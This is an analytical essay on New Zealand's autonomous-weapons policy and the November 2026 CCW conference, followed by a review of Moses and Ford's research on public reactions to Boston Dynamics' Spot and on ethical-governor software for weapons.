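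In 2022 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) set up a working group of officials and outside experts to help develop the policy. None of the eight outside members came from the Canterbury team, but MFAT chose them from people who had expressed an interest, so the team may not have applied. MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the group's meetings as "currently paused", so officials and outsiders have less of the regular discussion that Moses and his colleagues had wanted.

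### AUKUS and the defence industry

A new government took office in late 2023 and reaffirmed the policy in 2024. In Geneva, its diplomats continued to ask for binding rules. In MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a statement to the expert group, they backed a "two-tier approach" of banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. New Zealand was also a main sponsor of a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, according to MFAT's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025).

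This record is stronger than readers of the 2021 article might have expected. In early 2024, however, New Zealand also endorsed a voluntary, American-led declaration on the military use of AI. MFAT calls such initiatives interim measures on the way to binding rules. By supporting both, New Zealand could work with the United States while still asking for a treaty that Washington opposed.

The AUKUS pact has made the first obstacle harder to avoid. Australia, Britain and the United States announced it in September 2021, a month after the article appeared. The pact's first "pillar" will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, which New Zealand's anti-nuclear law bans from the country's waters. The second covers shared military technology, including AI and autonomous systems, and New Zealand has considered joining it.

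In November 2024 the government was still "exploring" whether to join the technology pact, the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) reported. The Defence Force's science and technology arm had held more than thirty in-person meetings with the three partners that year. A later briefing listed the possible risks of staying out, including damage to "relationships with close partners, interoperability, access to important capabilities", according to RNZ (2025). This resembles the worry Moses and colleagues had described. But declining to join the pact is different from supporting a treaty, so the briefing only partly supports their account.

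A contributor to The Conversation wrote that New Zealand's policy had become "increasingly murky" as pillar two became clearer. The formal position had hardly changed, but it had become less clear how New Zealand would apply that position if its partners asked it to help develop or use the weapons.

On the second obstacle, the government has gone well beyond protecting civilian research. In October 2025 the defence minister, Judith Collins, said she wanted technology companies to help New Zealand develop lethal weapons for export, according to RNZ's *Government unveils strategy for the defence industry* (2025). The strategy doesn't contradict the treaty policy, because a lethal weapon need not be autonomous, but it gives the government more reason to avoid a domestic law that would restrict the companies it is encouraging.

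### The Geneva conference of November 2026

When Twyford announced the policy in 2021, he said the evidence suggested that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in use on the battlefield. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes two attacks in Ukraine that have made that statement out of date. In 2024 a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut after AI identified the targets. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

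These attacks show how New Zealand's policy differs from the one its campaigners wanted. A ban on weapons that target people would cover the Bakhmut swarm but perhaps not the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was searching for fuel tanks. New Zealand's test of predictability might rule out the drone, but it would be harder to apply to the swarm, whose Ukrainian maker said that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. A government could argue that a weapon with such a reliable effect is predictable if only enemy soldiers are there.

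Members of the CCW, the UN treaty on conventional weapons, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Their expert group had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. By early September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, supported opening negotiations based on that text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation, which monitors autonomous weapons for the international campaign, also counted 130 states in favour of some binding instrument.

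The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November, with states promising further talks to develop rules within two years. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and that the final agreement left open whether any rules would be binding. Russia's procedural objections had also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said that delay put civilians at risk.

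In its stated policy, New Zealand sided with the countries that wanted binding rules and against the United States, which is some evidence against the idea that its military ties would keep it quiet. There is less evidence that it led. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the expert group's session in March 2026, and the 25 it named include Australia but not New Zealand. Speaking often is a crude measure of leadership, since diplomats also work through joint statements and private meetings, but one might have expected a government that had promised "a leadership role" in 2021 to speak more.

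Because the CCW decides by consensus, some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for negotiations elsewhere, according to Farge. New Zealand helped lead the talks outside the CCW that produced the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, and it passed a law to carry out the ban. The United States never joined that treaty, but the treaty allows its members to take part in joint operations with countries that still use the weapons. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would ease New Zealand's difficulty with its partners, although its soldiers might then fight alongside machines that New Zealand law prohibited.

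## The studies of robot dogs and ethical algorithms with Geoffrey Ford

Makers and funders of military robots often promise that the machines will save lives. Moses and Ford examined versions of that promise in the two academic articles they wrote for the Marsden project. *See Spot save lives*, published in the journal *Digital War* in 2021, is about the American company Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot the size of a large dog. *Encoding the Enemy*, published in *Global Society* in 2023, is about software meant to make weapons behave ethically.

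### Spot's military origins

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, paid Boston Dynamics to build a robot that could carry soldiers' gear over ground too rough for wheels or tracks. Work on the first model, BigDog, reportedly began in 2003. A bigger successor was too noisy for soldiers to use, and DARPA had abandoned it by late 2015.

By then the company had also used DARPA's money to develop smaller and faster machines. The first Spot, released in February 2015, ran on a battery, which made it quieter. US Marines tried it that year as a scout in a room-clearing exercise. According to Moses and Ford, this was apparently the last time the American military used one of the company's robots.

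Google had bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, and the company later passed to SoftBank of Japan and then to Hyundai. Its marketing shifted towards homes, factories and building sites. Spot became yellow, and its lease forbade customers to use it "to physically harm or intimidate people". But in 2019 the company's founder, Marc Raibert, said that it would "probably" have military customers, who would also have to obey the ban on harming people.

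### Scoring the tweets

To find out how the public had reacted, Ford collected 117,215 tweets from May 2007 to August 2020 that mentioned Boston Dynamics together with a word such as "dog" or "quadruped" or the name of a particular robot. He left out retweets to keep a few viral posts from dominating the sample, so a post shared by thousands of people counts only once. The analysis covers the 88,970 tweets in English, about three-quarters of the total.

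Ford scored them with VADER, a free program for sentiment analysis. In *VADER* (2014), its designers, Hutto and Gilbert, compared it with eleven established benchmarks. VADER uses a dictionary of words that people have rated from −4 (most negative) to +4 (most positive). According to vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, the program adjusts the ratings of the words in a text by a set of rules, adds them up and scales the total to between −1 and +1. One rule raises or lowers a word's rating when an intensifier such as "very" comes before it.

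An example on the npm page for *vader sentiment*, a JavaScript version of VADER, shows the arithmetic. The example sentence describes VADER as very smart, handsome and funny. "Smart" has a rating of 1.7, "handsome" 2.2 and "funny" 1.9, which add up to 5.8. "Very" adds 0.29 to "smart" and slightly less to "handsome", for a total of about 6.37. VADER then squares the total, adds 15, and divides the total by the square root of that sum, which gives 0.85. A researcher sets a cut-off on each side of zero to sort texts into positive, neutral and negative.

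None of these steps can detect irony. One tweet in the collection began "Great, just great" and then imagined herds of robot dogs roaming the Earth after the end of human dominance. "Great" has a rating of 3.1, so the first three words are enough for a score of about 0.85, and VADER classed the tweet as positive. It also classed as positive a tweet whose writer claimed to love the robots and welcomed them as "our inevitable future overlords".

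### What the scores and concordances showed

Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones in 103 of 117 months. The whole period covers 160 months, and the other 43 presumably had too few tweets to compare. In February 2018, negative tweets outnumbered positive ones, 35.5 per cent to 28.0 per cent. That month Boston Dynamics released a video of two Spots opening a door and walking through it. The video later passed 140 million views. In April 2020, when the news was about a hospital using Spot to assess possible COVID-19 patients from a distance, 55.8 per cent of tweets were positive.

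The company caused much of this attention itself. Eight of the ten busiest months coincided with the release of one of its videos.

Ford had extended VADER to show which words drove the scores, as described in *Text analysis*, and the researchers then read those words in concordances. They found that people often mixed praise with fear, in phrases such as "awesome and scary", and that the two partly cancelled out in the score. About a third of the uses of "like" were in phrases such as "looks like" and expressed no liking. Writers also conveyed fear through references that VADER's dictionary does not cover. They mentioned *Black Mirror*, a British television series with an episode about murderous robot dogs, 1,041 times and the *Terminator* films 400 times.

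Some of the fear came from journalists. Of the 300 occurrences of "doomed", 154 were in tweets quoting the opening of one article on the technology site Engadget.

Moses and Ford concluded that VADER had overstated positive feeling and understated negative feeling. That is plausible, but the concordances do not show how large the error was, and some errors go the other way. A person who writes "we're doomed" under a video of Spot dancing to Justin Timberlake may just be amused, yet VADER counts "doomed" as strongly negative. Scoring a random sample of tweets by hand and comparing the scores with VADER's would have given an estimate of the overall error.

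### The promise to "save lives"

Raibert said in 2019 that he was "really bothered" when journalists called the robots terrifying. He had earlier praised YouTube because it gave Boston Dynamics complete control over what viewers saw. Moses and Ford connect these remarks to a change in the company's publicity, which had shown robots hauling military equipment and later showed them dancing, fetching drinks and inspecting dangerous sites. During the pandemic, the company promoted Spot as a way to save lives.

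Saving lives had long been part of the military case for robots. John Blitch, a former US Army Special Forces officer, ran a DARPA robotics programme from 1998 to 2001. In 1999 he and Eric Krotkov wrote that robots could save lives by taking over dangerous tasks, giving soldiers better information, and making a force more effective and so reducing its casualties. The last claim counts only one side's casualties. Unlike a rescue robot, which may save anyone it finds in a collapsed building, a more effective army may save its own soldiers by killing more of the enemy.

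Moses and Ford argue that this ambiguity is useful to manufacturers, and they compare Spot with "humanitarian drones". Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Kjersti Lohne argued in 2014 that drone makers promoted humanitarian uses partly to find new government customers and partly to gain legitimacy amid criticism from activists and journalists. Similarly, a robot dog that people know from hospitals may make a military robot dog seem less alarming.

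Their best evidence comes from a competitor, Ghost Robotics, which grew out of a University of Pennsylvania laboratory. In October 2021 the company exhibited its Vision 60 robot dog at a US Army trade show with a remote-controlled sniper rifle on its back. After an angry reaction on Twitter, its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said the company could be proud if its robot had saved even one life. He also predicted that people would get used to such robots "just like armed drones", adding that "they just have to be socialized". Parikh came close to openly stating the strategy that Moses and Ford describe, though he was speaking for a different company.

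The tweets cannot show that the strategy works. Different people were probably tweeting in 2018 and 2020, so the figures do not show whether anyone who found Spot frightening later changed their mind. People tweeting during the pandemic were also responding to a useful job the robot was doing, and they may have liked the job more than the marketing. The data end in August 2020, more than a year before Ghost Robotics showed a robot dog fitted with a rifle. The angry reaction to it suggests that years of friendly videos had not made the public comfortable with an armed version.

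Moses and Ford accept that robot dogs have humanitarian uses, and Spot may since have saved lives in police work. In March 2024, a man barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a state police Spot three times, and the police pointed out that the bullets might otherwise have hit a person. Spot was protecting officers in an armed standoff, so the case also supports their point that life-saving and security uses are hard to separate.

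### Armed robot dogs by 2026

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including Unitree of China, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Armies still armed robots, using other suppliers or acting without the makers' approval. In May 2024 the Chinese army showed a rifle-carrying robot dog, which appeared to be a Unitree model, during an exercise in Cambodia. American special operations Marines tested armed Vision 60 robot dogs the same year, and the US Army tested one with an AI-assisted gun in Saudi Arabia. A Chinese state arms company displayed larger "robot wolves" at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, and they appeared in Beijing's Victory Day parade in September 2025.

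Moses and Ford had correctly warned that buyers could easily adapt these robots for combat. Their argument about public acceptance explains less of what followed, because a government that parades armed robots past its leaders is trying to impress people with the robots' power and has little need to make them seem gentle. Humanitarian marketing probably matters most where voters, shareholders or employees can obstruct a military contract.

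### Arkin's ethical governor

Today, a person with a remote control usually decides when a robot carrying a rifle should fire, but some engineers want to build the laws of war into the machine. *Encoding the Enemy* examines this kind of "ethical algorithmic war".

Ronald Arkin made the most detailed case for such weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which Moses and Ford cite. He argued that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and a desire for revenge, which robots lack. He also argued that a robot can hold fire until the target is confirmed, because it has no need to protect itself. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

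Arkin's design included an "ethical governor", a program that checks each decision to fire before the weapon carries it out. It allows an attack only if no prohibition in its memory forbids it and a positive instruction makes it necessary. It then looks for the way of attacking that would do the least harm to civilians. One of Arkin's test cases came from Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces had about 190 suspected Taliban fighters in a drone's sights but held fire because the men were at a funeral in a cemetery. A governor with a rule against attacking cemeteries would also hold fire.

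Arkin did not think such machines were ready, and he supported a moratorium until they could meet the standard. He claimed that they could one day do better than soldiers, not that they would be perfect.

### Schmitt and the choice of an enemy

In the cemetery case, the governor decides only whether the weapon may attack the men. It relies on somebody to judge that the Taliban are enemies and that these men belong to them. *Encoding the Enemy* examines these two judgments through the work of Carl Schmitt, whose theory of sovereignty Moses had already used to criticise R2P.

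Schmitt argued in *The Concept of the Political* that politics depends on distinguishing friend from enemy. The enemy is a group that one's own group is prepared to fight, and it need not be wicked. Schmitt thought that only the parties to a conflict could judge whether it had reached that point, and that no "previously determined general norm" could make that judgment for them. Targeting software consists of such norms, so by his argument it could not make the judgment either.

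Moses and Ford also cite Schmitt's 1929 lecture on neutralisation, in which he claimed that Europeans had repeatedly looked for neutral ground where their conflicts would end, and were now looking for it in technology. He thought they would be disappointed, because anyone can use technology. They cite a later essay, too, which argues against treating one side in a war as police and the other as criminals. Applied to ethical weapons, these arguments suggest that a government could present its own choice of enemy as the output of an impartial machine, and the people it kills as wrongdoers.

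The article's subtitle refers to the politics "within and around" this kind of war. The politics is within the software because designers choose its labels and thresholds, and around it because governments decide where to send the weapon and against whom.

A good reply to Schmitt is that the laws of war let each side choose its enemies, and then protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded on both sides. Arkin wanted to automate only those protections, so he could accept that the choice of enemy is political and still defend the governor.

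The reply works well when the enemy wears a uniform, but less well in the campaigns for which the United States developed much of its targeting technology. An essay on the anthropology blog CASTAC (2018) argued that algorithms for identifying terrorists had radically changed who counts as a combatant. During Barack Obama's presidency, American officials counted men of military age killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved otherwise. A weapon that followed this rule could record no civilian deaths even if it had killed civilians. Emery, in *Probabilities towards death*, calls it a myth that better battlefield technology makes Western warfare inherently more ethical.

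### What Delphi can and cannot judge

Moses and Ford's example of machine ethics is Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments from crowdsourced collections (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi was a civilian project of the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, but DARPA paid for part of it through a programme on machine common sense. Moses and Ford also cite that programme's concept paper.

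Delphi handles small changes of context fairly well. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On 92.8 per cent of the examples it had not seen, its verdict matched the judgment people had supplied, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Jiang and colleagues call the model descriptive because its correctness is measured by agreement with those people, and they acknowledge that it has pervasive biases and is inconsistent.

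The more serious difficulty for a weapon is that Delphi judges a description somebody else has written. It can distinguish a bear that threatens a child from one that does not because the sentence includes that fact. In war, people often disagree about the equivalent fact. If an intelligence system describes a man on a roof as an enemy spotter, a moral model may approve an attack that it would reject if the system described him as repairing a water tank. The political decision that interests Moses and Ford has then happened before the ethical software runs.

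DARPA has since taken up the subject directly. Its ASIMOV programme, with $5 million in the agency's 2024 budget request and another $22 million planned for 2025, aims to create benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous weapons, according to The New Republic. The companies funded include the arms manufacturers RTX and Lockheed Martin. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, said that the agency did not assume a computer could capture ethics but thought it useful to find out. The philosopher Peter Asaro doubted that a computer could learn ethics from billions of examples, since people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. Even a successful benchmark would require people to decide the correct answers in disputed cases.

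### Whether a machine would behave better than a soldier

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now studies military technology, describes an incident in Afghanistan that challenges Arkin's argument. A girl of about five or six walked around his team's position, apparently reporting it to Taliban fighters, and nobody on the team considered shooting her. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity as militaries expand* reports that Scharre believes a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired. Arkin could answer that the law permits such a shot without requiring it, and that programmers could add a rule against firing at children. But they would have to think of that rule beforehand, along with all the others that a decent soldier follows without being told.

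In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) question whether the absence of emotion is an advantage. They point out that systematic killing was part of some of the darkest episodes in history, although supporters of military AI increasingly present it as desirable.

Both sides can cite the 1968 massacre at My Lai in Vietnam. American soldiers, angry about recent losses, killed several hundred unarmed villagers, which is the kind of crime Arkin hoped machines would prevent. But their captain had told them that the civilians would have left for market and that anyone still there would be the enemy or a sympathiser. A robot that accepted that briefing could have killed the villagers without anger. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw the killing, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and got some of them out.

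Thompson was an exception, however, and most of the soldiers present did not refuse. A governor with a firm rule against shooting unarmed people who pose no threat might have blocked such shots every time, whatever the captain said. It would need sensors good enough to recognise such people, which engineers may eventually build. It would also need a rule that commanders could not change, and that depends on the government that owns the weapon.
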